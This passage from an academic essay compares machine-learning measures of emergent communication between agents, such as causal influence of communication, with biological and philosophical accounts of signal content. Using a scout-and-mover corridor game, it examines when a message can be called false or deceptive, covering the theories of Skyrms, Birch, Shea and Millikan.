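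Instantaneous coordination, a measure from Jaques and colleagues (2018), uses the formula for speaker consistency but replaces the sender's next action with the receiver's. In the corridor game it is 1 bit, because the scout sends the two messages equally often and the mover's act depends entirely on which one it gets.

This measure averages over all situations, so it misses responses that depend on context. Lowe and colleagues imagine an agent that always truthfully announces its next action, in games with random payoffs. The other agent picks the best reply, which depends on both the announcement and the payoffs. Over many games, each reply follows each announcement equally often, so the measure is zero even though the second agent relies on every message.

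The measure can also be too high, because a shared observation could produce a positive score even if the receiver ignored the messages. If the mover had a camera like the scout's and ignored the messages, it would still detour whenever the scout sent m1, and instantaneous coordination would still be 1 bit. Lowe and colleagues, however, list a positive score as sufficient for positive listening.

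### The causal influence of communication

To avoid such problems, Lowe and colleagues proposed a measure based on intervention, the causal influence of communication (CIC). Jaques and colleagues developed a variant at the same time. We calculate it over a number of test games, and in each game we

1. hold fixed what the two agents observe,
2. read off the probability p(m) that the sender would send each possible message m,
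3. give each message to the receiver in turn and read off the probability p(a | m) of each action a,
4. work out the overall probability of each action, p(a) = Σₘ p(m) p(a | m), and
5. add up Σₘ Σₐ p(m) p(a | m) log [p(a | m) / p(a)].

CIC is the average of these sums. Because the observations stay fixed within each game, responses that depend on context no longer cancel out, and the effect of a shared observation can't be mistaken for influence.

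By the formula, a message that changes nothing contributes log 1 = 0, so the lowest possible CIC should be 0. But the minimum values that Lowe and colleagues report are 1.386, 1.792 and 2.303 for the three sizes of game. These are the natural logarithms of 4, 6 and 10, the numbers of available messages. The paper doesn't explain this. We would get exactly these values by giving all messages equal weight and then dividing by their probability one time too many inside the logarithm.

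Only the excess over the minimum can reflect influence. The average CIC values were 1.408, 1.797 and 2.303, so the excess was 0.022, 0.005 and 0.000. In a 2×2 game, a message that completely determined the receiver's action could add as much as 0.69. CIC was within 2% of its minimum in 89% of the 2×2 games and nearly all of the larger ones, so the messages had almost no effect on what the agents did.

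### Why a perfect scout can score zero

The scout and the mover should be a clear case of influence, since the mover does whatever the message tells it to do. But the result depends on where we get p(m). The algorithm takes it from the sender's own policy. Suppose the corridor looks blocked. The scout then sends m1 with probability 1, so the overall probability of a detour is also 1, and the only term with any weight is

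1 × 1 × log₂(1 / 1) = 0.

The same happens when the corridor looks clear, so CIC is 0.

If we instead give m1 and m2 a weight of 0.5 each, the overall probability of a detour is 0.5, and we get

0.5 × log₂(1 / 0.5) + 0.5 × log₂(1 / 0.5) = 1 bit.

Bouchacourt and Baroni (2019), in *Miss Tools and Mr Fruit*, describe the same problem. If one agent nearly always says u, and the other always repeats what it hears, the usual measure will be close to zero despite complete influence. They therefore use equal weights in a related measure, the message effect. It compares the receiver's reaction to the message it actually got with its average reaction to all the messages it might have got:

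ME = Σ_z p(z | m) log [p(z | m) / p̃(z)].

Here z is the receiver's next action, including any reply, and p̃(z) is the probability of z when all messages are equally likely. In the corridor game, m1 and m2 each have a message effect of 1 bit.

The next table shows CIC as the scout becomes less reliable. The mover follows the learned code in the first three rows.

| | CIC, scout's own probabilities | CIC, equal weights | Average payoff |
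|---|---|---|---|
| Scout follows the code | 0 | 1 bit | 5 |
| Scout sends the wrong message one time in ten | 0.47 bits | 1 bit | 4.75 |
| Scout tosses a coin | 1 bit | 1 bit | 3.75 |
| Mover ignores the scout and goes straight | 0 | 0 | 4.5 |

If messages are weighted by the scout's probabilities, CIC goes up as the messages get worse, and it is the same for a perfect code as for a mover who ignores the messages. Equal weights fix the second problem, but they also count messages that are never sent. If the scout always sent m1, and the mover would go straight on if m2 ever arrived, equal weights would give a CIC of 1 bit even though no message had ever made a difference. Weighting by the scout's probabilities measures how much the variation in its messages matters in a given situation, while equal weighting measures how the mover is disposed to respond. The disposition seems more relevant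 to whether m1 has content, provided we leave out messages that play no part in the practice.

Researchers still use measures of both signalling and listening. The 2025 work on emergent communication for visually impaired people reports context independence, which measures only the sender. Researchers have also applied CIC, which measures listening, to language models.

### Do animal signals inform or influence?

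In the third row of the table, m1 and m2 have as much influence as any message could, but they carry no information about the corridor. Biologists have long argued over whether influence without information is enough to make something a signal.

Researchers who study animal signals distinguish broadcast information from transmitted information, two quantities that closely match the machine-learning measures. Stegmann (2018), in *The Content of Animal Signals*, attributes the terms to Wiley. Broadcast information is the mutual information between signals and the states they are about. Transmitted information is the mutual information between signals and the receiver's responses, which is what instantaneous coordination measures. Several studies in the 1950s and 1960s estimated transmitted information. Stegmann doubts that it can capture content, since we do not normally take a signal to be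 about its effect on the receiver. A command might be an exception, but the measure still only shows what receivers do, and people can disobey a command without changing what it means.

Owren, Rendall and Ryan (2010), in *Redefining animal signaling*, propose defining signals by their influence. They complain that biologists define a signal as anything that conveys "encoded information" but never define that phrase. Information in Shannon's sense is only a correlation, but biologists treat it as something that senders put into a signal and receivers take out. Owren and colleagues also accuse the field of confusing information with meaning, though Scarantino (2010) notes that they used the two terms interchangeably themselves in an earlier paper.

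Their best example is the túngara frog. The male's mating call always has a "whine" and sometimes adds a "chuck". The whine alone attracts females, but adding a chuck makes the call more attractive, even to females of related species whose males never produce one. One of the two hearing organs in the female's inner ear is most sensitive close to the chuck's strongest frequency. Males seem to have begun exploiting a sensitivity that was already there, so the chuck could work without carrying any information about the male.

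Seyfarth, Cheney and colleagues (2010), in *The central importance of information in studies of animal communication*, reply that this leaves out the receiver's side. If a signal has no useful information for receivers on average, "receivers should evolve to ignore that signal", as Searcy and Nowicki put it, and then senders gain nothing by producing it. For example, if deep calls make rival frogs retreat, this response will last only if it benefits the frogs that retreat, as it would if deep calls came from stronger opponents.

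Seyfarth and colleagues also cite experiments in which the response to a call depends on more than its sound. On hearing an eagle alarm, vervet monkeys on the ground look up or run into a bush. Those in a tree may run down and into a bush, and those already in a bush usually do nothing. Diana monkeys normally give their own leopard alarm when they hear a leopard growl. They don't if they have recently heard another Diana monkey's leopard alarm from the same place, but they still do if the earlier call was an eagle alarm. The growl and the leopard alarm sound very different, so the monkeys seem to have remembered what the first call indicated.

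These experiments also show why we should not require a visible response every time, although the receiver must be disposed to use the signal in some circumstances. The eagle alarm still has content for a monkey that is already in a bush. A call may also affect only what the animal does later, when it hears something else. CIC in its basic form covers only the receiver's next action, and Lowe and colleagues accept that it needs to be extended to longer stretches of behaviour.

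The corridor game supports the argument about receivers. When the scout tosses a coin, the mover gets 3.75 by obeying the messages and 4.5 by ignoring them and going straight, so a mover that can learn will stop listening. When the scout follows the code, the mover gets 5 by listening. But the argument assumes that the receiver can change. Owren and colleagues point out that animals use the same senses to find food and avoid predators, and may be unable to lose a sensitivity that others exploit. They expect that receivers are often somewhat worse off as a result. A trained network could have a similar weakness if a message shifted its output merely by being unlike anything in its training.

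The effect on receivers explains why senders produce signals, and the information in the signals usually explains why receivers keep responding, but neither defines content. John Maynard Smith defined signals by their effects, with stricter conditions than most who take this approach. *John Maynard Smith’s notion of animal signals* reports that he required a signal to change another organism's behaviour to the sender's benefit, to have evolved to do so, and to work through an evolved response in the receiver. This excludes pushing someone out of the way. But the definition does not specify what a signal's content is, even though Maynard Smith assumed that signals have content.

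### Training agents to have influence

If influence made a message meaningful, rewarding influence might produce a meaningful code. Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019) tested this and some alternatives in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*. They wanted to stop agents from getting stuck, as they often do, in a pooling equilibrium, where the speaker's messages are uninformative and the listener ignores them.

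Eccles and colleagues added extra goals to the agents' training. The speaker's was positive signalling, which means its messages should vary a great deal overall but much less for a given experience. Directly maximising the mutual information between messages and experience gave poor results, so they set a target for how random the messages should be given the speaker's experience, typically half the maximum.

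The goal was for the listener to act differently than it would without the message. Eccles and colleagues estimated how it would act without the message by replacing the messages with zeros. They also trained the network to respond to zeros with its average behaviour across messages, which removes much of the problem that zeros would be an unfamiliar input. In a further comparison, they rewarded the speaker for influencing the listener, as Jaques and colleagues had done.

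In one task, the speaker and the listener each saw a different handwritten digit. The speaker sent one of 20 messages, and the listener had to name the sum of the two digits. Without communication, the listener can only guess the speaker's digit and is right a tenth of the time. A run counted as good if the agents' final accuracy was above 20%. In the other task, Treasure Hunt, one agent could see which of four tunnels held a treasure but could not reach it, while the other could reach it but had to search for it. A run of this task counted as good if it beat the best of 50 runs without communication. The table gives the share of good runs out of 50.

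| Extra goal in training | Adding digits | Treasure Hunt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 28% |
| Listener reacts to messages | 88% | 64% |
| Speaker signals positively | 98% | 84% |
| Both of these | 100% | 94% |

Rewarding the speaker for influence produced no good runs in the digit task and no significant improvement in Treasure Hunt. Eccles and colleagues give a convincing explanation for the digit task. For any given listener, the same message has the greatest effect whichever digit the speaker sees, so a speaker rewarded for influence gains nothing by making its messages depend on the digit.

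Training the listener to react was more successful because it gives the speaker an incentive to choose its messages carefully. The reward for the task then favours pairs whose messages and reactions fit together. Reacting is not useful in itself, and Eccles and colleagues warn that most ways of making actions depend on messages hurt performance.

Eccles and colleagues also checked one of the resulting codes by intervention. In a typical Treasure Hunt run, one symbol went with treasure in the rightmost tunnel about 75% of the time. When they overrode the channel and sent only this symbol, the searching agent reached that tunnel after 36 steps on average, compared with 101 steps when they left the channel alone. This is better evidence than a correlation or a high CIC, because it shows that the symbol sends the receiver to the place it indicates.

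### When influence harms the sender

In the training experiments so far, the agents had the same goal. *Emergent Communication under Competition* (Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues, 2021) examines what happens when their goals differ. The sender and receiver each had a target on a circle, and the two targets were separated by an angle b. The sender was given its own target and sent a message. The receiver, which was given neither target, then picked a point. Each agent's loss was the angle between that point and its own target. At b = 0° the agents had the same interests, and at b = 180° one agent's gain was always the other's loss. Without communication, each agent's expected loss was 90°.

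When messages came from a fixed vocabulary, the agents communicated less the further apart their targets were, and hardly at all past about 120°. When messages were continuous numbers, the combined losses suggested that much more information was getting across, even at 120° and 150°. But the receiver was landing almost exactly on its own target, which left the sender with a loss close to b, so the sender would have been better off without the channel. Noukhovitch and colleagues call this manipulation, as distinct from communication, which benefits both sides. They don't think continuous messages always lead to manipulation, and they also found it in some runs with a fixed vocabulary.

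CIC can't detect the difference, since the receiver depends on the message in both cases. The combined reward can't either, because at b = 120° a receiver that hits its target every time produces a combined loss of 120°, well below the 180° the agents would have without communication. Noukhovitch and colleagues suggest summing the squares of the two losses when choosing between training runs, because this favours an even split. But complete exploitation at 120° still scores better on this measure (0² + 120² = 14,400) than no communication (90² + 90² = 16,200). They call the measure a heuristic and recommend checking that each agent does better than it would without the channel.

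An agent that gains nothing from communication may learn to avoid it. In a bargaining game, Noukhovitch and colleagues let two agents reveal or hide parts of their proposals for dividing a pool of items. When neither could see the other's proposals, the agent that moved first took nearly everything, and it learned to hide all of its own proposals. Under different rules, which left both agents badly off without communication, they learned to communicate and both did better.

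A manipulated sender's messages lack one half of the mutual dependence that Planer and Godfrey-Smith require, though we might still say they have content because the receiver learns something true from them and uses it. The receiver responds as it does because of how the messages vary with the sender's target, but its response doesn't explain why the sender keeps sending them. The sender just fails to stop revealing information about its target. Its messages are closer to the small lip movements that, on a theory Owren and colleagues discuss, once revealed that a dog was about to bite.

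### Influence in both directions

Bouchacourt and Baroni tested for influence and information in the same agents. In their game, one agent sees a fruit and the other sees two tools, and together they must find the better tool for that fruit. A knife is good for a hard apple, for example, and a spoon may be better for a peach. They take turns sending one of ten symbols until one of them picks a tool, and both get a reward if the choice is right. Roles and turn order are random, so each agent learns to play both roles.

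Agents that could remember earlier turns chose correctly 97.4% of the time with a channel and 88.5% without one. They did well even without a channel because some tools are useful for most fruits. Bouchacourt and Baroni counted a game as two-way communication if each agent sent at least one message with an effect above 0.1. 78% of the games with a channel met this criterion, as did about 4% of those without.

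The agents without a channel found another way to communicate. The one with the tools might skip its turn only if the first tool had a round end, and the other could take this into account. A measure of influence based only on the official messages would miss such a code.

Bouchacourt and Baroni trained classifiers to guess the objects from the conversation, to find out what the messages were about. A classifier given the messages of the agent with the fruit correctly named the fruit 37% of the time, compared with about 6% for guesses based on how common each fruit was. Classifiers given the other agent's messages correctly named the two tools 32% and 25% of the time, compared with about 9% and 8%.

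The messages carried information about the objects and affected what the other agent did, but that effect may not have come from the information the classifiers found. The best tool depends on properties such as whether the fruit is hard or has a pit, and a message about hardness would also help a classifier guess the kind of fruit. To tell which information mattered, one would have to change the message and see whether the choice of tool changed to suit a harder fruit or a different kind of fruit.

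The message effect also does not show whether the agents succeeded. A message that leads the other agent to the wrong tool can have as large an effect as one that leads it to the right tool. Likewise, m1 would influence a mover just as much if the mover always did the wrong thing. The classifiers do not show whether the agents succeeded either, because Bouchacourt and Baroni trained them only on conversations from games in which the agents chose correctly.

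## What would make a message false?

To call m1 false when the corridor is clear, we need a way to give it a content that isn't determined just by when the scout sends it. Neither the information in a message nor its effect on the receiver gives us that.

### The problem of error

*Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!*, an internet forum post, illustrates the difficulty with a child learning a word. Someone says "dog" and points to a dog four times out of five, but points to a tree the fifth time. The word could mean a dog, in which case the speaker is wrong a fifth of the time, or a tree, in which case the speaker is wrong four fifths of the time. It could also mean "probably a dog, possibly a tree", in which case the speaker is never wrong. If the meaning of a word is just the change it should make to a listener's probabilities, we have to accept the last reading, and then nobody can use the word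 falsely.

Philosophers call this the problem of error. To solve it, a theory of content must allow the vervet's leopard call to represent a leopard even when the vervet is looking at a cheetah. A closely related difficulty is the disjunction problem, in which theories based on correlation tend to make a signal's content a list of all its causes joined by "or". The call then means "leopard or cheetah", which is true whether the vervet sees a leopard or a cheetah.

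The vervets' behaviour doesn't settle what their "leopard" call means. Withrington reports in *Teleosemantics and Animal Communication* that vervets give the call for several mammalian carnivores, though mainly for leopards. Perhaps it means "large carnivore", in which case a call given for a cheetah is true. Young vervets provide better evidence of error. They give eagle alarms for many birds that are not raptors and snake alarms for snakelike objects, and they improve with age. If the early alarms are mistakes, the young vervets are getting better at using the calls correctly. On a theory based on correlation alone, we can say only that their calls used to mean something vaguer.

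Skyrms's account, on which a message says only that one of the states it leaves open obtains, has the same trouble. Birch proves this with two conditions. For a message m to be false in state s, both must hold:

- A. The message rules out s, so P(s | m) = 0.
- B. Someone sends m at least once when s obtains, so P(s | m) > 0.

Skyrms treats these probabilities as frequencies in the population, so A and B contradict each other. For example, m2 has the content that the corridor is clear. It would be false if the scout sent it even once when the corridor was blocked. But then m2 would no longer rule out a block, so it would have no propositional content that could be false.

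Birch thinks that lowering the standard, so that m rules out s if P(s | m) is below 0.01, would sacrifice too much, for reasons that go back to Dretske. A signal that carries information about one event should also carry the information that event carries, and a signal that carries two pieces of information should carry their conjunction. Thresholds break both principles because small risks add up. Two claims that are each 99% probable may be only 98% probable together. Such a threshold also wouldn't help with m1, because the corridor is clear half the time the scout sends it.

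Skyrms offers a substitute for falsehood, which he calls misinformation. Birch (2019) explains in *Altruistic Deception* that Skyrms counts a signal as misinformation if it lowers the probability of the actual state or raises the probability of another one. When the corridor is clear, m1 lowers the probability of "clear" from 0.75 to 0.5, so it is misinformation. But a helpful message that narrows four possibilities down to two is also misinformation, because it raises the probability of whichever of the two isn't the actual state.

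If we judge whether a signal misleads only by what it does to the probability of the actual state, a predatory firefly's imitation of a mating flash may not count as misleading. In the forum post's version, a patch of forest holds a mate with probability 1/3 and a predator with probability 1/6, and a flash doubles the probability of a predator to 1/3. So when a predator flashes, the probability of the true state goes up. In *Animal deception and the content of signals*, Fallis and Lewis raise the same puzzle about mimicry in general. They ask how the receiver has been misled if it correctly learns that it faces either the real thing or a mimic. They also conclude that answering this requires a different account of propositional content.

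### The nearest separating equilibrium

Birch proposes that content depends on the information a signal would carry under better conditions. The philosopher Dennis Stampe suggested something similar in 1977, but there is still no agreement about what the better conditions are. Birch takes them from game theory. He finds a signal's propositional content by applying Skyrms's rule at the nearest separating equilibrium, where each state has its own message. This makes error possible because condition A now has to hold at that equilibrium, while condition B has to hold in the actual population.

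Another option is to define a signal's content as the information it has the function of carrying, so that a false signal is a malfunction. Birch doubts that this suits communication between animals, because a sender that profits from a false alarm may be working exactly as natural selection shaped it to.

Which separating equilibrium counts as nearest depends on the game and on how the population currently behaves. If the population is already at a separating equilibrium, that one is nearest, and no signal is false. If the game has separating equilibria but the population isn't at one, the nearest is roughly the one that senders and receivers could reach by changing their behavior least. If the game has no separating equilibrium, we look for the smallest change to the game that would create one.

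Birch illustrates the last possibility with the Philip Sidney game, which Maynard Smith named after an Elizabethan poet who, according to legend, gave his water to another wounded soldier as he lay dying. One player is either needy or healthy and can signal at a cost c. The other can donate water at a cost d. The water is worth a to a needy player and a smaller amount b to a healthy one. The players are related to a degree r, so the sender also bears a share rd of the donor's loss. If

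b > c + rd,

a healthy player gains by begging successfully. The game can then have a hybrid equilibrium, in which needy players always signal, healthy players sometimes do, and the donor responds to only some of the signals.

At the hybrid equilibrium the signal rules out neither state, so it has no propositional content under Skyrms's rule. But if the cost of signalling rose until c + rd was at least b, healthy players would no longer gain by begging, and there could be a separating equilibrium at which only needy players signal. Birch takes the signal's content from the nearest separating equilibrium, so on his account it means that the sender is needy, and it is false when a healthy player sends it. Birch argues that a separating equilibrium at which only healthy players signal exists only for biologically implausible values, so it will rarely be the nearest.

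Birch admits that there may be no nearest equilibrium. With 100 states and 99 signals, for example, 98 of the signals might each go with one state while the last covers the remaining two. Adding a signal could create a separating equilibrium, but nothing determines which of the two remaining states the new signal would take. Strictly, the account then gives no content to any of the signals, even the 98 that work perfectly.

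Birch also admits to a partition problem. His account only works once we have divided the world into states. If leopards and cheetahs count as different states, the vervets are not at a separating equilibrium, and the call about the cheetah may be false. If "large cat" is a single state, they may already be at one, and the call is true. One could treat two states as the same if they always lead to the same payoffs, but Birch points out that payoffs in nature probably depend on very fine differences. He offers no solution and notes that every theory based on information has this problem.

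Skyrms and Barrett add a case where the nearest equilibrium exists but assigns the wrong content. Three states are equally likely. The sender uses signal 1 in states 1 and 2. In state 3 it uses signal 2 one time in a hundred and signal 3 otherwise. The receiver nearly always responds to signal 1 with the act that suits state 1. The smallest change that gives each state its own signal is to move the rarely used signal 2 to state 2. On Birch's account, signal 2 therefore means state 2, though the sender has only used it in state 3. Skyrms and Barrett take content from an equilibrium only if actual behaviour is close to it, so for them signal 2 means state 3. This seems right, because a hypothetical future use of a signal shouldn't override its settled present use.

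Birch's false signals come from senders that can tell which state they are in and gain by hiding it. The scout gains nothing by misleading the mover and makes mistakes only because its camera does. If the states are camera readings, the scout and the mover are at a separating equilibrium, so m1 means "looks blocked" and is never false. If the states are the conditions of the corridor, there is no separating equilibrium, because no rule for sending messages can separate conditions that the camera fails to distinguish.

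We would then have to change the game, most obviously by repairing the camera. Birch's model has no term for how accurately a sender perceives, but we can add one. If the camera gave no false alarms, the scout would send m1 only when the corridor was blocked. So m1 means "blocked", and it is false half the time.

Birch's repair can therefore handle a perceptual error, provided we have already decided that the messages are about the corridor. Suppose shadows cause all the camera's false alarms. If we count "block or shadow" as one state, the code is already separating, the camera needs no repair, and m1 is always true. This is the same problem we had with the leopard and the cheetah.

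### Functional content step by step

Shea and colleagues look instead at what keeps a signal in use. A state belongs to a message's functional content if the receiver's response to the message does well in that state and this success helps explain why both sender and receiver keep behaving as they do. The idea is close to Millikan's view that a signal represents the state that "has historically explained why the receiver has fulfilled its functions", as Artiga puts it in *Teleosemantic Modeling of Cognitive Representations*. For example, a vervet's snake call means "snake" even if most such calls are false alarms, because the response is beneficial when there are snakes.

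The calculation for a message m has five steps:

1. Check that sender and receiver are at an equilibrium that selection or learning maintains, and that the receiver responds to m differently than to at least one other message.
2. Work out each side's baseline, which is its average payoff if the receiver ignores all messages and always performs the one act that is best for the receiver on average.
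3. Work out what each side gets in each state when the receiver responds to m, and keep only the states in which both get more than their baselines.
4. For each state that remains, take the amount by which the payoff exceeds the baseline (the smaller amount if the two sides differ) and multiply it by P(s | m).
5. Divide each result by the total, so that the entries add up to 1.

If sender and receiver have the same payoffs and the receiver always responds to m with act a, the fourth step gives

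x(s) = P(s | m) × [u(s, a) − v],

where v is the baseline. States that fail the third step get zero. The final list resembles a list of probabilities, but each entry measures how much a state contributes to keeping the message in use. If only one entry is above zero, the content is that state. If several are, the content is that one of those states obtains.

In the corridor game, a mover that always detoured would get 0.25 × 6 + 0.75 × 2 = 3 on average, and one that always went straight would get 0.75 × 6 = 4.5. The baseline is therefore 4.5. The mover responds to m1 by detouring:

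| | Corridor blocked | Corridor clear |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff from a detour | 6 | 2 |
| Amount above 4.5 | 1.5 | none |
| Multiplied by the probability given m1 | 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 | 0 |
| Functional content of m1 | 1 | 0 |

So m1 means that the corridor is blocked, even though the corridor is clear half the time when the scout sends it. In those cases m1 is false. The mover responds to m2 by going straight, which yields 6 when the corridor is clear, so m2 means "clear".

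Skyrms's rule gave m1 no propositional content about the corridor because m1 leaves both states open. Functional content can't leave every state open, because the baseline is the best average the receiver can get from any fixed response, and no response can beat that average in every state. So any message with functional content would be false in at least one state.

A message can even be false more often than it is true. Suppose the camera raised false alarms in a share f of clear corridors. The average payoff would be 6 − 3f, which is above the baseline as long as f is less than a half. With f just below a half, the corridor would be clear for nearly 60% of the scout's m1 messages, and m1 would still mean "blocked". If f were above a half, the mover would do better to ignore the scout, so the code would no longer be an equilibrium and m1 would lose its functional content. Birch's account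 has no such limit, because we can always imagine repairing the camera, however bad it is.

### Too few messages

Functional content can also be narrower than informational content when nothing has gone wrong. Shea and colleagues take a "bottleneck" case from Skyrms, with three equally likely states but only two messages. Sender and receiver get the same payoffs:

| | Act A | Act B | Act C |
|---|---|---|---|
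| State 1 | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| State 2 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| State 3 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

The sender and receiver do best by using one message for states 1 and 2, which the receiver answers with act A, and the other for state 3, which it answers with act C. Their average payoff is then 7. Without signals, the receiver would do best to perform act C every time, for an average of 4. Act A yields more than this baseline in state 1, where the payoff is 7, but only matches it in state 2, where the payoff is 4. So the message for states 1 and 2 has the informational content "state 1 or state 2" but the functional content "state 1".

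The message is therefore false whenever the sender uses it in state 2. Shea and colleagues overlook this when they write that their later deception case is the only one so far with false content. The result is hard to accept because the sender has no better message for state 2, and the receiver gets 4 by acting on this one. Without signals, the receiver would perform act C and get nothing.

Whether the message is ever false also depends on a small difference in payoff. If act A had a payoff of 4.5 in state 2, the same rules would be in equilibrium and the baseline would still be 4. But the message would have the functional content (0.86, 0.14, 0), that is, "state 1 or state 2", and it would never be false.

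Birch notes that on this account a signal can be false and still help the receiver, which is an advantage if we want to allow for white lies among animals. His example is the pied babbler, a bird whose fledglings associate a purring call with food. Adults also purr when there is no food, to lead fledglings away from predators. But a sender that has too few messages isn't telling a white lie, and the bottleneck case suggests that the baseline is a poor test of whether a message helped on a particular occasion.

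### A false mating signal

Shea and colleagues have a better case for functional content in a model of courtship. Males are of high or low quality and always want to mate, while females want to mate only with high-quality males. If a pair mates, the male gets a payoff of 2, and the female gets 2 if he is of high quality and 0 if he is of low quality. If they don't mate, each gets 1. Males can send a signal, which reduces their payoff by 1/4 if they are of high quality and by 1/2 if they are of low quality.

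In one equilibrium, all high-quality males and some low-quality males send the signal. Females accept half the males that send it and none of the others. Half the signals come from high-quality males, so the signal's informational content is (0.5, 0.5), which rules out neither quality. A female that ignored signals would do best never to mate, so her baseline payoff is 1. A female that accepts half the males that signal gets 1.5 on average from high-quality males and 0.5 from low-quality ones. Signaling reduces a male's payoff by 0.25, so high-quality males average 1.25, which is also above their baseline of 1. The signal's functional content is therefore "high quality", and it is false when a low-quality male sends it.

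This allows a precise account of deception. For Shea and colleagues, a sender deceives a receiver when a message with false content leads the receiver to do something that benefits the sender and harms the receiver. If a low-quality male signals and the female refuses him, he has only attempted to deceive her.

Shea and colleagues also use functional content to distinguish deception from withholding information. In another of Skyrms's games, a different act is best for the receiver in each of two states, and gives the receiver 10 and the sender 2. A third act gives the receiver 8 and the sender 10 in both states. The sender uses the same message for both states, so the receiver can't tell them apart and chooses the third act. Skyrms counts this as deception because the message raises the probability of a state that does not obtain. For Shea and colleagues, the sender is only withholding information,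 because the message means that one of the two states obtains, which is true whenever the sender uses it, and the receiver still does better than its baseline of 6.7. Their description fits better with how we judge people who say something true but less than they know.

Skyrms and Barrett applied the method to fireflies, and the result matched their own account. A willing *Photinus* female and a hungry *Photuris* both gain when a male approaches their flash, but the male gains only if he finds the *Photinus* female. Sender and receiver both benefit only in that case, so the flash means that a *Photinus* female is there and ready to mate.

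Deception doesn't always need a message with false content. *Deception as Mimicry* (Artiga and Paternotte, 2023) defines deception by the receiver's state of mind, broadly understood. A stick insect deceives a bird because its shape has the function of making the bird represent a branch where there is none. This definition covers camouflage, but it assumes that the bird's internal state already has content that can be false.

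### Four versions of the corridor game

The next table compares functional content with the measures from machine learning. Shared information is the mutual information between the messages and the corridor. Listening is the causal influence of communication, with all messages weighted equally.

| | Shared information | Listening | Average payoff | Functional content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scout and mover follow the code | 0.31 bits | 1 bit | 5.0 | yes |
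| Mover ignores the scout and goes straight | 0.31 bits | 0 | 4.5 | none |
| Mover does the opposite of what it learned | 0.31 bits | 1 bit | 2.5 | none |
| Scout tosses a coin | 0 | 1 bit | 3.75 | none |

When the mover ignores the scout, it responds the same way to both messages, so neither message has functional content. If the scout chooses its message by tossing a coin, the mover would do better to stop listening, so the pair is not at an equilibrium.

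The inverted mover's scout sends informative messages, and the mover responds to them as strongly as possible, so the pair shows both positive signalling and positive listening. But the mover gets 2.5, far less than it would get with no messages. Signalling and listening together don't guarantee functional content, because the information has to lead the receiver to acts that suit the state.

The equilibrium requirement stops us from saying that m1 means "clear" when the mover is inverted. Either member of the pair could do better by changing its rule, so there is no stable practice for that content to explain. If we looked only at the payoffs, we would conclude that m1 means "clear", because the inverted mover goes straight on m1 and gets 6 when the corridor is clear.

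A practical check, based on the payoff column, is to compare a trained pair's payoff with the best it could get without messages. Eccles and colleagues used something close to this baseline in Treasure Hunt, where they counted a run as good only if it beat the best of 50 runs without communication. Beating the baseline shows that the messages help, but not what any one of them means.

### Useful signals without content

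Some messages that help sender and receiver still have no functional content. Shea and colleagues discuss a game with four equally likely states in which one act always pays both sides 2. At one equilibrium, the sender uses the same message for states 1 and 2. The receiver's response pays 5 to the sender alone in state 1 and 5 to the receiver alone in state 2. Each side averages 2.5 from this message, so both are better off than they would be without signals. But they never both gain in the same state, so the message has no shared content. One could give the message a separate content for each side, "state 1" for the sender and "state 2" for the receiver, or treat the two states as a single state in which both gain. Shea and colleagues haven't found a rule for merging states that avoids making every case of partial pooling look like perfect signalling.

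Costly signals are another exception. The Philip Sidney game has separating equilibria at which both players are worse off than they would be without signalling. Each state has its own signal and the donor responds correctly, but the two players never both beat their baselines in the same state, so the signals have no functional content. Birch's account can handle these signals because the players are already at a separating equilibrium. Shea and colleagues could accept that such signals have no content, but they also suggest comparing the equilibrium with nearby situations in which both players do worse.

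In other cases, the lack of content seems right. In the courtship model, females always reject males that don't send the costly signal, which gives both sides exactly their baseline. Silence therefore has no functional content, although it shows that a male is of low quality. In the game in *When Less is More* (2025), a sender sees a coin toss, chooses whether to tell the truth or lie, and gains only if the receiver guesses wrong. Their interests are completely opposed, so there is no state in which both beat their baselines. Which report is true is fixed by stipulation. If the reports have content, it must come from somewhere else, such as the ordinary use of "heads" and "tails".

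The equilibrium requirement is a problem for agents still in training. Birch objects that it rules out deception away from equilibrium. Under the strict definition, neither message would have functional content if the scout sent the wrong one one time in ten, because the scout could still improve. Yet the pair would average 4.75, and its messages would clearly be helping somewhat. Skyrms and Barrett read the account as allowing content even far from equilibrium, but that would bring back the strange result for the inverted mover.

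A reasonable compromise is to require only that the agents be close to an equilibrium, as Skyrms and Barrett do in their account. The unreliable scout's messages would then keep their contents, and m2 would be false one time in 20, when the scout made a mistake about a blocked corridor. How close the agents must be is a matter of judgment. Early in training, when they are far from a stable code, it is probably best not to assign functional content.

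### The choice of baseline and states

We might handle the bottleneck case with a different baseline, comparing the payoff in each state with what the receiver would get in that state without signals. The shared message would then help in state 2, where the receiver gets 4 instead of 0, so it would mean "state 1 or state 2" and would never be false. In the corridor game, m1 would still mean "blocked", because a detour gains 6 when there is a block and loses 4 when there isn't. But m2 would lose its content, since the mover would go straight even without signals. We could accept this and treat m2 as a kind of silence, but it seems odd that "the corridor is clear" should mean nothing just because clear corridors are common enough for the mover to take the risk.

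Payoffs can also be hard to compare between agents. When sender and receiver come from separate populations, Shea and colleagues rescale their payoffs so that each side's maximum is 1. This matters because the fourth step takes the smaller of two gains, and which is smaller depends on the scale.

The choice of states can leave a message with no content. Suppose we describe the corridor game in terms of camera readings. When the corridor looks blocked, it really is blocked half the time, so a detour has an average payoff of 4. This is below the baseline of 4.5, so m1 has no functional content, even though the mover is right to detour, because going straight would have an average payoff of only 3. The content is lost because this description merges "blocked" with "clear but looks blocked", whereas merging two states in the four-state game gave a message a content. The functional account therefore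 supports "blocked" as the content of m1 only if we describe the game by what the mover's payoff depends on, which the scout can't see directly.

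## Is content fixed by the producer or by the consumer?

The scout responds to how the corridor looks, but the mover's payoff depends on whether it is blocked. Anyone who thinks a message gets its content from its function has to decide which of these determines the content.

Teleosemantic theories hold that content depends on function. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), they use a notion of function that allows for malfunction. For example, the pineal gland has the function of secreting melatonin even when it is too damaged to secrete any. Most of these theories allow for malfunction by defining function historically. An item's etiological function is whatever past selection preserved items of its kind for doing. A signal can then be false in roughly the way that a gland can malfunction. Many proponents accept learning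 as a form of selection, alongside biological evolution. We can assume for now that training a network also qualifies.

### Millikan's theory

Ruth Millikan's version, first set out in 1984, starts from cooperation between a sender, which she calls the producer, and a receiver, which she calls the consumer. For example, when a beaver senses danger, it slaps the water with its tail, and other beavers dive for cover. Her account requires that evolution or learning has shaped the producer and consumer to work together. They can be two animals or two parts of one animal, such as a sensory system and a motor system.

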